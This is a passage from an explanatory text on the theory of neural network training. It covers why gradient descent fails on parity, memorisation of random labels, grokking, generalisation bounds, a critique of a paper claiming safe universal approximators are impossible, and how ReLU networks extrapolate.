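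With 30 bits, the network has 961 adjustable numbers and can compute each of the billion targets exactly. Switching from one target to another only requires changing some input weights from 0 to 1 or back.

### How little the gradient depends on the subset

Any two different parities are uncorrelated. The product of the label for S and the label for another subset S′ is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets. Flipping one of those bits changes the sign of the product, so the product is 1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the other half. A guess that gets 29 of the 30 positions right therefore predicts the labels no better than a coin toss.

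Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this means for training. Let f be the function that the network currently computes, and let gⱼ(x) be the sensitivity of its output to weight j. If the expected loss is half the average of (f(x) − label)², its derivative with respect to weight j is

average of f(x)gⱼ(x) − average of label × gⱼ(x).

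Only the second average depends on S, and it is the correlation between one parity and the function gⱼ. The 2ⁿ parities behave like perpendicular vectors of length 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of their correlations with gⱼ add up to no more than the average of gⱼ². The mean squared correlation over all subsets is therefore at most that average divided by 2ⁿ. Adding up over all the weights gives the theorem:

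*variance of the gradient across subsets ≤ G²/2ⁿ,*

where G² is the average over inputs of the sum of all the gⱼ(x)². The bound holds at every setting of the weights and for every architecture, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove it for the hinge loss as well. The size of the network matters only through G. If G grows polynomially with n, it can't make up for the factor of 2ⁿ.

For n = 30, the variance is at most G² divided by 1.07 billion, so the gradient for a typical subset differs from the average over all subsets by about G/33,000, the square root of that bound. A gradient estimate from a batch of 1,000 examples has a sampling error of around G/32, a thousand times larger than the part that depends on S. Reducing the sampling error to G/33,000 would take about a billion examples, as many as there are different inputs.

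Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also used the hinge loss to train networks on parities, with one hidden layer of 10n ReLUs, which is more than enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew. At around n = 30, the networks still did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

The same problem arises for some smooth functions. On strings of bits, the parity label equals cos(πv·x), where v has a 1 for each position in S and a 0 elsewhere. Parity is therefore a wave in an unknown direction, a kind of function for which Barron's theorem gives adjustable neurons an advantage. Its Barron constant is at most π√n, or about 17 for 30 bits. An earlier theorem of Ohad Shamir covers periodic functions of v·x when the inputs follow a smooth distribution and v has a known length but an unknown direction. It shows that the variance of the gradient across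 directions shrinks exponentially as both the length of v and the number of inputs grow. A cosine's Barron constant, however, grows only in proportion to the length of v. A function can therefore be easy to approximate by Barron's measure even when the gradient contains almost no information about it.

### Learning from averages alone

In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, Kearns (1998) studied learners that never see individual examples and can only ask for averages over the input distribution. Each answer may be off by up to a small tolerance. For example, a learner can ask what share of inputs have a 1 in the third position and the label −1. Kearns introduced this restriction because any class of functions that can be learned this way can also be learned from examples when some labels are wrong at random.

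Parities are the standard exception to what statistical queries can learn. Kearns proved that no efficient statistical-query learner can learn them. In Zhao's statement of the result, the learner needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance. The query about the third position shows why. Its exact answer is one quarter for every subset except the empty set and the set containing only position 3, so an answer of one quarter rules out at most those two of the 2ⁿ candidates.

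Each component of the gradient of the expected loss is also an average over inputs. Gradient descent that uses these averages at limited precision is therefore a statistical query algorithm, so the theorem applies to it however deep or wide the network is.

Proofs that gradient descent fails need to assume some error in the gradient, because with exact arithmetic a carefully designed network could amplify even a difference of 2⁻ⁿ between two gradients. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that one such proof works only if an adversary chooses the errors. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, assume only random noise. They consider networks of polynomial size whose gradients have Gaussian noise with a variance of at least 2^(−n/10). If the step size and the derivatives are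 at most 2^(n/10) and n is large enough, fewer than 2^(n/10) steps can't bring the accuracy above 1/2 + 2^(−n/10). For 300 bits, 2^(n/10) is about a billion, but the theorem gives no minimum n, so it may not apply at 300.

### Solving for the subset with forty examples

Another algorithm solves the problem almost at once. Let vⱼ be 1 if position j belongs to S and 0 if it doesn't, and rewrite the labels as 0 for even and 1 for odd. Every example then gives one linear equation,

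v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ = label,

in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose that n = 3 and the examples are 110 (odd), 011 (odd) and 111 (even). They give v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 1 and v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the third leaves v₃ = 1, because −1 and 1 are the same number in this arithmetic. The second equation then gives v₂ = 0 and the first gives v₁ = 1, so S contains positions 1 and 3. This is Gaussian elimination, the ordinary school method for simultaneous equations.

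About n random examples are enough to identify the right subset of n bits. A wrong subset disagrees with the right one on half of all inputs, so it fits N random examples with probability 1/2ᴺ. With 30 bits and 40 examples, the chance that any wrong subset fits them all is less than one in a thousand. The number of arithmetic steps grows as n³, which is 27,000 for 30 bits.

Gaussian elimination assumes that the labels come from a parity, whereas gradient descent on a network does not. The network doesn't fail for lack of data. Abbe and Sandon note that the number of examples a network needs grows only polynomially with its size, provided that training finds the weights with the lowest sample loss. The variance bound also uses the gradient of the expected loss, so it already assumes unlimited data. The labels are correct, the data are sufficient and the 30-ReLU network can represent the target,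 so the failure is entirely optimisation error.

Gaussian elimination depends on perfect labels, because a single wrong equation can change the whole solution. When a fixed share of the labels is wrong at random, the problem becomes much harder. The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, from *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000), takes slightly less than exponential time. It runs in polynomial time if the label depends only on about the first log n × log log n bits. Algorithms limited to statistical queries can't learn even that smaller class efficiently, so some classes can be learned efficiently from noisy labels but not from statistical queries.

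### Flat saddle points instead of bad local minima

A common explanation for failed training is that gradient descent gets stuck in a bad local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves even though much better settings exist. In 1989 Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved that networks with two linear layers have no such minima, and later theorems extended this to deeper linear networks. Theorists have hoped that such results would explain why training works so well in practice. But linear networks can't represent parity, so these theorems don't show what happens when the target is hard to learn.

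Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, study tree tensor networks, which can represent parity and are still simple enough to analyse. Each node combines the lists of numbers it receives from its children into a new list, and its output is linear in each incoming list separately. To compute parity, the bit 0 enters as the list (1, 0) and the bit 1 as (0, 1). Each node receives two lists and has eight adjustable numbers, which can be set so that it outputs the parity of its two inputs. A balanced tree of n − 1 such nodes computes the parity of all n bits. With other settings, the same kind of network can compute the parity of any subset of the bits, so these networks can represent functions that gradient descent can't learn efficiently.

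Their main theorem, which they checked in the proof language Lean, is that if the network can represent the target, every minimum-norm local minimum of the expected squared loss is a global minimum. Weights are minimum-norm if no other weights with a smaller sum of squares give the same function. If training starts at a minimum-norm point and takes infinitely small steps, it stays at such points. Even when the weights are not minimum-norm, if the loss is above its minimum, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising.

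The difficulty can instead come from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. Furman and colleagues examine the point where every adjustable number is 1/2, which makes the network give even and odd equal weight for every input. They prove that moving a small distance r from this point lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). At an ordinary saddle point, the reduction is proportional to r². With 32 bits and r = 0.1, the bound at this saddle point is a constant times 10⁻¹⁷, compared with a constant times 10⁻² at an ordinary one.

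The saddle is so flat because the output of a node at the bottom of the tree doesn't depend on its two bits when the node's eight numbers are all equal. Unless a network's output depends on every bit, it has no correlation with the parity of all n. All n/2 bottom nodes must therefore change before the loss can drop, and the drop is proportional to a product of at least n/2 small changes.

This result concerns one chosen point and one target, the parity of all the bits. Furman and colleagues don't show that training passes near the point or how long it would stay there. They also note that some ordinary neural networks have bad local minima. But the theorem does show that the absence of bad minimum-norm local minima can't explain successful training in general, because a model without them can still contain targets that gradient descent can't learn efficiently. The variance bound is stronger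 evidence about parity, since it holds at every setting of the weights in every architecture. It also fits the impression of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that their failures came from uninformative gradients rather than local minima or saddle points. The gradient is also uninformative near a very flat saddle point, so the two accounts are compatible.

### Parities that gradient descent can learn

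The variance bound is weaker when there are fewer candidate subsets. If S has only 4 of 30 bits, there are 27,405 possible subsets instead of about a billion. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on such sparse parities, with 2 to 4 relevant bits out of 10 to 30. Each kind learned the parity perfectly within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of trials, at one or more of the step sizes tested. The number of steps grew roughly like n to a power proportional to k, the number of bits in S. That growth is manageable for k = 3 but not for large k. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets.

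In most of these runs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly. Barak and colleagues found that the weights were improving steadily throughout the plateau. If training were a random search, some runs would succeed early, but they saw none that did in a million trials. When the bits are coded as 1 and −1, the gradient for a weight on a relevant bit depends on how the neuron's on-off pattern correlates with the parity of the other k − 1 relevant bits. For an irrelevant bit, it depends on the correlation with a parity of k + 1 bits, which is usually smaller. The weights on the relevant bits therefore grow slightly faster, long before the predictions improve. With large k, both correlations are tiny, and the difference between them is too small to detect in the noise.

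At the other extreme, where S contains every bit, there is only one candidate, so the variance bound rules nothing out, and whether training works depends on the starting weights. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) compare two random starts for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and inputs coded as 1 and −1. If every input weight starts at 1 or −1, gradient descent learns the full parity perfectly in a polynomial number of steps. If the weights start as Gaussian random numbers, noisy gradient descent does no better than chance after any polynomial number of steps.

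The first initialization works because its weights are all 1 or −1, so each neuron adds up n terms that are each 1 or −1. For n = 4, the sum is 4, 0 or −4 if an even number of the terms are −1, and 2 or −2 if an odd number are. Each neuron's input therefore determines the parity, up to a sign that depends only on its weights, and the output layer only has to convert that input to the parity. Gaussian weights destroy this pattern. Abbe and colleagues show that learning still succeeds after small perturbations of the weights, of order 1/n, and describe the successful initialization as a special case.

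Narrow networks can fail to learn the parity of all their input bits even when trained on every possible input, so missing data can't be the cause. Peri and colleagues trained networks with 10 and 16 hidden ReLUs on every string of a given length, for lengths up to 17 bits. In theory, these networks can compute the parity of up to 10 and 16 bits respectively. Neither reached its limit in training, though the wider one did better. There were only three runs per length, so the exact point of failure is uncertain.

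Abbe and Sandon's theorem from the previous section, which shows that stochastic gradient descent on single examples can imitate another algorithm, also covers parity, even with a small amount of noise in the gradients. Gaussian elimination can learn parity from the details of individual examples. A gradient from a single example contains those details, while averaging over many examples blurs them together. The method needs specially constructed starting weights, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to run a learning algorithm this way. Claims that parity is hard for stochastic gradient descent therefore have to specify the starting weights, the batch size or the noise.

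### Labels for the intermediate steps

Parity also becomes learnable when training gives the learner more than the final label. Kim and Suzuki code the bits as 1 and −1 and multiply the k relevant bits in pairs, level by level, as in the target of Ren and colleagues. Their model is a one-layer transformer that runs repeatedly on its own output, producing one product at a time. If the loss covers every intermediate product, and training supplies the correct earlier products at each step, one gradient step is enough to learn any such parity. The number of examples required grows slightly faster than n².

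At each step, the learner only has to find the right pair among the bits and the products so far. With 64 bits and k = 32, the last step has 94 values and so 4,371 possible pairs. Without intermediate labels, the learner has to find the right subset of 32 bits among about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. In Kim and Suzuki's experiments with 100,000 examples, a transformer trained only on the final label made almost no progress. With all the labels and the correct earlier products, it learned the parity. When the model had to work from its own earlier products, mistakes accumulated and training failed, unless a filter blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

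Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had found a similar effect with pictures. Each input was a set of k small images, each showing a line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines sloping downwards. Training on the final label alone was much slower than training with an extra label for each line's slope. When k was large, training on the final label alone made no progress, even with eight times as many steps.

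This help requires someone to label the intermediate products, and for an unknown parity, anyone who can do that already knows which bits belong to S. The result is more useful for tasks where people know the steps of a solution but don't want to program them by hand.

### Worst-case hardness and very wide networks

The results on parity concern gradient methods, and another algorithm succeeds where they fail. Researchers have also asked whether any algorithm can always find the best weights efficiently. Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete*, considered a network of three threshold neurons, two hidden and one output. They proved that deciding whether some weights fit a given training set is NP-complete. An efficient method for this problem would also give efficient methods for thousands of others, such as finding a delivery route within a given length,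 and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Later papers extended this to other networks. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that training the single ReLU mentioned in the first section is hard, by translating the set cover problem into training data. In set cover, the task is to choose a given number of sets that together contain every element of a list. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) proves the stronger result that training only slightly more complicated networks is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Choosing the architecture can also be hard, as *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows for finding the fewest neurons that will do.

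These worst-case theorems show that no efficient method works for every training set unless P = NP, but the training sets in the proofs are artificial, and ordinary ones may be much easier. The theorems also assume a network of fixed size, while people who train networks can add neurons.

Adding enough neurons makes the training loss easy to reduce. Suppose the hidden neurons are random and fixed, and far outnumber the N training examples. Fitting every label exactly then means solving N linear equations for the output weights, and with so many unknowns a solution almost always exists. The squared loss is convex in the output weights, so it has no bad local minima and gradient descent can reach zero loss. Training all the layers can work similarly. Barak and colleagues recount that work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Simon Du, Arthur Jacot and others established that in some settings gradient descent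 keeps the weights close to their starting values. Training then behaves like a convex problem with fixed features. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime.

For parity, this doesn't help with new inputs. Two million fixed neurons can fit a million examples of a 30-bit parity. But the 2³⁰ possible parities are uncorrelated, so two million fixed functions can capture on average at most two million parts in 2³⁰ of a parity's squared size, or about 0.2%. The mean squared error over all inputs, averaged across the parities, is therefore at least 0.998, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs 0. Malach and colleagues prove more generally that statistical queries can learn a class of functions efficiently only if some set of fixed features approximates it at least weakly. The networks that learned sparse parities succeeded because their hidden weights moved away from the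 starting values.

The very wide network reaches the lowest possible loss on its training examples, so its optimisation error is zero. Its failure on the other inputs counts as estimation error under the convention for choosing among many sample minimisers, even though the target and the labels are the same as for the 30-ReLU network.

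## Networks trained on random labels

The very wide network at the end of the previous section fits every training example but predicts almost nothing about other inputs. Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989 that N hidden neurons can fit any N points, so a network that fits every training example always exists, even when the labels are random. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds such fits in ordinary networks.

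### Fifty thousand photographs with meaningless labels

Their main data set was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. They replaced every training label with a random class and trained several networks with the same settings. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The other two networks in this table have plain layers of 512 neurons.

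| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

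All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images made of random noise. A larger Inception network, trained with random labels on ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, fit 95.2% of the labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing.

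When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every training label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had therefore learned the pattern in the remaining labels while also memorising the random ones.

In this experiment, approximation and optimisation both succeed. Random labels are equally likely for every image, so the training target T gives each class a score of 1/10 whatever the image. Any of these networks can represent that function by setting its last weights to zero. Suppose we use squared loss, with a correct score of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the other nine. T then has an expected loss of 0.9, while a network that gives one class a score of 1 and the rest 0 has an expected loss of 1.8. Memorising the labels is twice as bad as ignoring the images. Since the sample loss is almost zero, nearly all of the distance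 from T is estimation error. (The labels are also not what anyone wants, but that is specification error.)

The experiment also shows that classical bounds on the estimation error can't explain the good results on true labels. These bounds depend on a family's capacity, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary labels, and they become useless here because the networks can fit arbitrary labels on all 50,000 images. More generally, any bound that depends only on the architecture, the training method and the number of examples must also hold for random labels, where training and test accuracy differ by 90 percentage points, so it can't explain the good results either.

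### Regularisation

Regularisation discourages a network from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. Weight decay, for example, shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images, such as random crops. Random cropping and weight decay together raised the small Inception's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%. With weight decay, the small Inception still fit random labels perfectly, but the small AlexNet failed to converge on them.

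Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation. Their results support this, but regularisation can still improve generalisation considerably. On ImageNet, test accuracy was 59.8% without it and 77.84% with data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

### Fitting any labels with 2N + d weights

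Zhang and colleagues showed that 2N + d parameters are enough to fit any labels on N inputs of dimension d, instead of the usual N(d + 2), because all the neurons can share the same d input weights. For 50,000 CIFAR images, each cropped to 2,352 values, that is 102,352 parameters. The small Inception network has sixteen times as many.

The construction uses one shared weight vector to project the N inputs onto different points on a line. It then places one ReLU's bend just before each point. The first ReLU alone determines the output at the first point, the first two determine it at the second, and so on, so we can solve for the output weights one at a time.

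For example, suppose that three inputs land at 1, 2 and 3, the bends are at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, 0 and 1. At the first point, the first ReLU has the value 0.5, so its output weight must be 2. The other two weights are then −6 and 10. The network

2 max(0, x − 0.5) − 6 max(0, x − 1.5) + 10 max(0, x − 2.5)

fits all three labels exactly. At x = 4 its output is 7, although every label was 0 or 1.

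### Nearly all perfect fits are useless

The same theorem shows how many different fits a large family contains. It applies to all 60,000 CIFAR images at once, with the true labels on the 50,000 training images and any labels on the 10,000 test images. The test images can be labelled in 10 to the power 10,000 ways, and for each way, some network with 60,000 hidden neurons gives those labels while also fitting the training set perfectly. On average, these labellings are right on 10% of the test images, and fewer than one in 10 to the power 6,800 reaches the small Inception's 85.75% accuracy.

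The no-free-lunch theorem makes this counting argument into a statement about learning:

*Suppose that there are finitely many inputs and K possible labels, and that every function from inputs to labels is equally likely to be the true one. Then, on inputs outside the training set, every learning method has an expected accuracy of 1/K.*

Among all functions that agree with the training labels, each of the K possible labels occurs equally often at any other input, so any prediction there is correct for one in K of these functions.

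Assuming that all functions are equally likely means assuming no prior structure. Changing one pixel in a photograph of a cat would then change the correct label nine times out of ten, which nobody believes about photographs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites a version without this assumption, in which every learning method does badly on some distribution, though not necessarily on one that occurs in practice.

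The parity problem shows how much structure helps. There, 40 examples were almost always enough to determine the label of every other 30-bit string, but they would determine only their own 40 labels if every function were possible.

A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, an idea that *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces to Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition. The theorem of Hornik and colleagues guarantees that good and bad fits both exist, but which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias.

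### From a lookup table to a rule

Zhang and colleagues got good and bad predictions from the same architecture by changing the labels. A network trained on modular addition can produce both in a single training run, with the labels unchanged. Adding two numbers modulo 113 means taking the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols and has to learn from examples how they combine.

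Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, one of many such operations they studied in *Grokking*. It fitted that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps but had hardly any success on the other half until step 100,000. It took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect on both. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

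Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer had learned when trained on addition modulo 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. More than 10^18,000 complete tables of answers agree with those training pairs, and only one is the addition table.

The trained network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, for some whole number k. It adds two numbers by adding their angles, using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 when c is correct.

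One value of k isn't enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is too large by 8 still scores 0.998. The network used five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one that is too large by 8 scores about 1.4. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved performance.

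"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" divides the training of a network on modular addition into three phases. In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs. It then gradually developed a method of adding numbers as rotations around a circle, until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on the held-out pairs jumped only then. Barak and colleagues found similar hidden progress in networks learning sparse parities.

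The sample loss was already very low when the network had only memorised the pairs, so the optimisation error was small throughout. The estimation error was large at first but almost disappeared later with the same number of examples, so the number of examples alone can't determine it.

A single network can also combine a rule with a lookup table. Power and colleagues trained networks on equations, some of which had wrong answers. The networks learned them all, but up to about 1,000 wrong answers had little effect on how well the networks solved new equations.

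However, the networks did not learn every rule. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training examples, even when these made up 95% of the table.

### Why training favours some fits over others

Zhang and colleagues showed that, for linear models, gradient descent starting from zero finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and label 5. The weights (5, 0) fit it, as do (1, 2) and infinitely many others. Gradient descent starts at (0, 0) and changes the weights in proportion to the inputs at each step, so it ends at (1, 2), the fit with the smallest sum of squares.

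Small weights alone do not explain generalisation. On images of handwritten digits, one model had a test error of 1.2%. After a standard transformation of the images, the error fell to 0.6%, although the size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) rose from about 220 to 390.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain delayed generalisation by the size of the weights. In their account, training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only when they are of intermediate size. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data long before its weights shrink enough for it to generalise. They used this account to produce the delay on images, language and molecules, and to remove it on arithmetic.

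Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, though. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without some form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delayed generalisation even in linear regression, so it isn't specific to neural networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the circular features to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights favour some frequencies over others.

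Wilson (2025) argues more broadly, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, that a learner should be able to represent every plausible function but prefer the simpler ones among those that fit. For example, a polynomial of degree 150 with larger penalties on the coefficients of higher powers of x follows a straight line when the data do, but it can also fit pure noise.

Wilson measures simplicity by how far one can compress the trained network, and uses a bound that is decades old. Fix a code for describing networks before seeing the data. If the code describes a network in K bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

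expected error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)).

The bound holds for all networks at once, and unlike capacity bounds, it can be lower for a network trained on true labels than for one trained on random labels. Describing 50,000 random labels with ten possible values takes about 166,000 bits. Describing a network that has memorised them takes about as many, and the bound on its error is then 107%, which guarantees nothing. If a network that fits the true labels compresses to 10,000 bits, its error on new images is at most 26%, with 95% confidence. Wilson reports an actual bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

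Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why simple functions generalise. Any code chosen in advance gives a valid bound, even one that gives useless functions short descriptions and good classifiers long ones. A bound is therefore good only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data. They know of no theorem that connects an individual function's simplicity to generalisation without such an assumption.

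The objection is correct, but it leaves Wilson's bound intact. A network that fits its data and compresses well has a guarantee, whatever the reason it compresses. As evidence for the missing assumption, Wilson also cites a 2024 study by Micah Goldblum and colleagues, which found that neural networks and real-world data both tend towards low complexity. The assumption is therefore an empirical finding about real data, and it could fail for a particular task.

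Wilson also doubts that gradient descent is the source of the preference. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until they found some that fitted the data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. This suggests that, among functions that fit the data, those that generalise well take up much more of the space of weights than those that generalise badly, even though there are far more bad ones. The method is much too slow for large training sets, so it can't settle the question for large networks.

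Many researchers who study the inside of trained networks favour a more specific idea, that training is an approximate search for short programs built from reusable parts. The circular method for modular addition and the car detector built from wheel and window detectors both fit this idea well. But parity also has a very short program, and gradient descent fails to find it. The formula x³ + xy² + y is short too. If training does search for programs, "short" can't simply mean short in ordinary mathematical notation, and it must also matter whether small changes to the weights can lead to the program step by step.

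### Letting the network grow with the data

Theory guarantees that a universal family leads to the right function in one setting, where the network starts small and is enlarged as the data grow, but slowly enough that it can't memorise the data. Hornik and colleagues suggested this approach in 1989, under the name "method of sieves". Halbert White, one of those colleagues, proved in 1990 that it works. According to Barron's summary, the overall error of the estimated network goes to zero as the numbers of examples and neurons increase.

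White's theorem requires the network to grow with the number of training examples, N, so that the approximation error vanishes, but slowly enough that the estimation error vanishes too. Barron's later bound shows that both errors vanish when the width grows as √N. It gives no such guarantee when the width grows as N, as it does in the constructions that fit any labels.

The theorem establishes the fifth claim on Shalizi's list for networks that grow at a suitable rate. It assumes that training finds the best fit at each size, so it does not cover optimisation error. The network converges to the training target T, which is the wrong function if the labels are systematically wrong. *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses the same approach and also derives rates of convergence.

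Statisticians call this kind of convergence consistency. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, point out that many other methods have it, including nearest-neighbour rules, which label a new input from the most similar training examples. Because convergence can take a prohibitive number of examples, they conclude that learning complex tasks is practically impossible unless people build carefully designed biases into the architecture. Later results count against the strict form of this view. Wilson reports that trained vision transformers can respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks, which are designed to do so.

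White's theorem doesn't explain the results on CIFAR-10 either. The small Inception has 33 weights per training image and can memorise all the labels, which a sieve is meant to prevent.

### Yao's argument that universal approximators cannot be safe

A universal family contains many bad functions. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) concludes from this that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. Yao argues that any useful universal approximator must have "catastrophic" points almost everywhere, where a tiny change in the input greatly changes the output.

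The main argument has two steps. First, large networks can approximate every smooth function, and almost every smooth function is full of catastrophic points, so a randomly chosen large network is almost certainly full of them too. Second, a useful network must be able to approximate catastrophic functions, so it must be catastrophic itself.

The first step relies on a theorem of Hassler Whitney that doesn't support it. Whitney showed that a typical smooth map from the plane to itself has folds along curves and cusps at isolated points, which leaves most of the plane free of both. Even if the step were correct, it would apply to networks chosen at random rather than the trained networks people use.

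The second step is invalid because we can't infer what a particular network does from what its family contains. Universal families also contain close approximations to every safe function, so the same reasoning would prove that every network is safe. The small Inception's family includes networks that fit the training labels and get nearly every test image wrong, yet training on true labels produced one that got 85.75% of test images right. We need evidence about training and the data to tell whether training selects a bad function, because the family contains the same functions either way.

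Yao also calculates how large a safe network can be. For two inputs and changes of size 0.001, the limit is about 0.00003 neurons, so even a single neuron would be unsafe. But changing the input of max(0, x) by 0.001 changes its output by at most 0.001. The calculation counts every bend, however slight, in a ReLU network as a catastrophe. A network that approximates x² between 0 and 1 with 100 straight pieces changes slope by 0.02 at each bend. With 1,000 pieces, it has about ten times as many bends, but the slope changes by only 0.002 at each, and the network follows the curve more closely. The formula also gives a lower size limit for smaller input changes, although a network that withstands large changes must also withstand small ones.

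Yao's best evidence is the existence of adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a network classifies them wrongly. Yao takes them as proof that real tasks are unstable. But the correct label of an altered cat picture is still "cat", so the intended function's output hasn't changed, and the instability is in the learned function. Adversarial examples are a real problem with trained networks, and researchers found them by testing those networks, without any theorem about universal families.

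Near the end of the paper, Yao concedes that training tends towards networks that are stable around the training data, but adds that this guarantees nothing outside the training distribution. This more modest claim is correct, but it also holds for learners that aren't universal approximators, such as a straight line fitted to data from a narrow range and then used far beyond it.

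## CoinRun and behaviour outside the training inputs

A ReLU network fitted to a sine wave goes wrong outside its training range much as a straight line does. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 2π, and the network uses 100 ReLUs to join points on the curve with straight segments. In that range, it stays within 0.0005 of sin x. Past 2π it has no more bends, so the last segment continues with a slope of almost 1. At 4π the network outputs about 6.28, but the sine is 0.

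Other continuations fit the training data just as well as this one. Adding a neuron, c max(0, x − 2π), changes nothing between 0 and 2π, whatever the value of c. With c = 10, the output at 4π rises to about 69. The neuron outputs zero on every training input, so the gradient for c is zero, and gradient descent leaves c at its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it.

### How trained networks continue a curve

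In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) trained networks with 512 hidden neurons on four simple functions, using inputs between −5 and 5 with a gap in the middle. Outside that range, the ReLU networks continued in straight lines, while the tanh networks, whose activation function rises from −1 to 1, levelled off. The paper proves that, at any depth and width, a ReLU network approaches a linear function far enough out in any direction, and a tanh network approaches a constant. Because no straight line can approximate sin x with a worst-case error below 1 over the entire number line, no ReLU network can either.

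Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that ReLU networks become nearly linear just outside the training range, where straight lines fitted their outputs with an R² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). For very wide networks with one hidden layer, in the neural tangent kernel regime, they proved that the slope converges at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. Networks trained on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions all extrapolated badly.

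A different activation can help. Ziyin and colleagues proposed x + sin²(x), which they call Snake. A Snake network trained on part of a sine wave continued it at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong height. They also proved that wide enough Snake networks can approximate any continuous, piecewise smooth periodic function on the whole number line, a result they call a "universal extrapolation theorem". But data from a bounded interval can't show that a pattern repeats forever. The activation supplies that assumption, which would be wrong for a process that only looked periodic during training.

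Xu and colleagues also prove that a very wide ReLU network can extrapolate when the target is linear. If the training inputs cover every direction from the origin, the network converges to the target everywhere as the data grow, even far outside the training range. This helps explain some successes on harder problems, such as finding the shortest path on a road map. That calculation repeatedly adds road lengths and takes the smallest total. If the minimum step is built into the architecture, the network only has to learn addition, which is linear, and can then handle maps larger than those in training.

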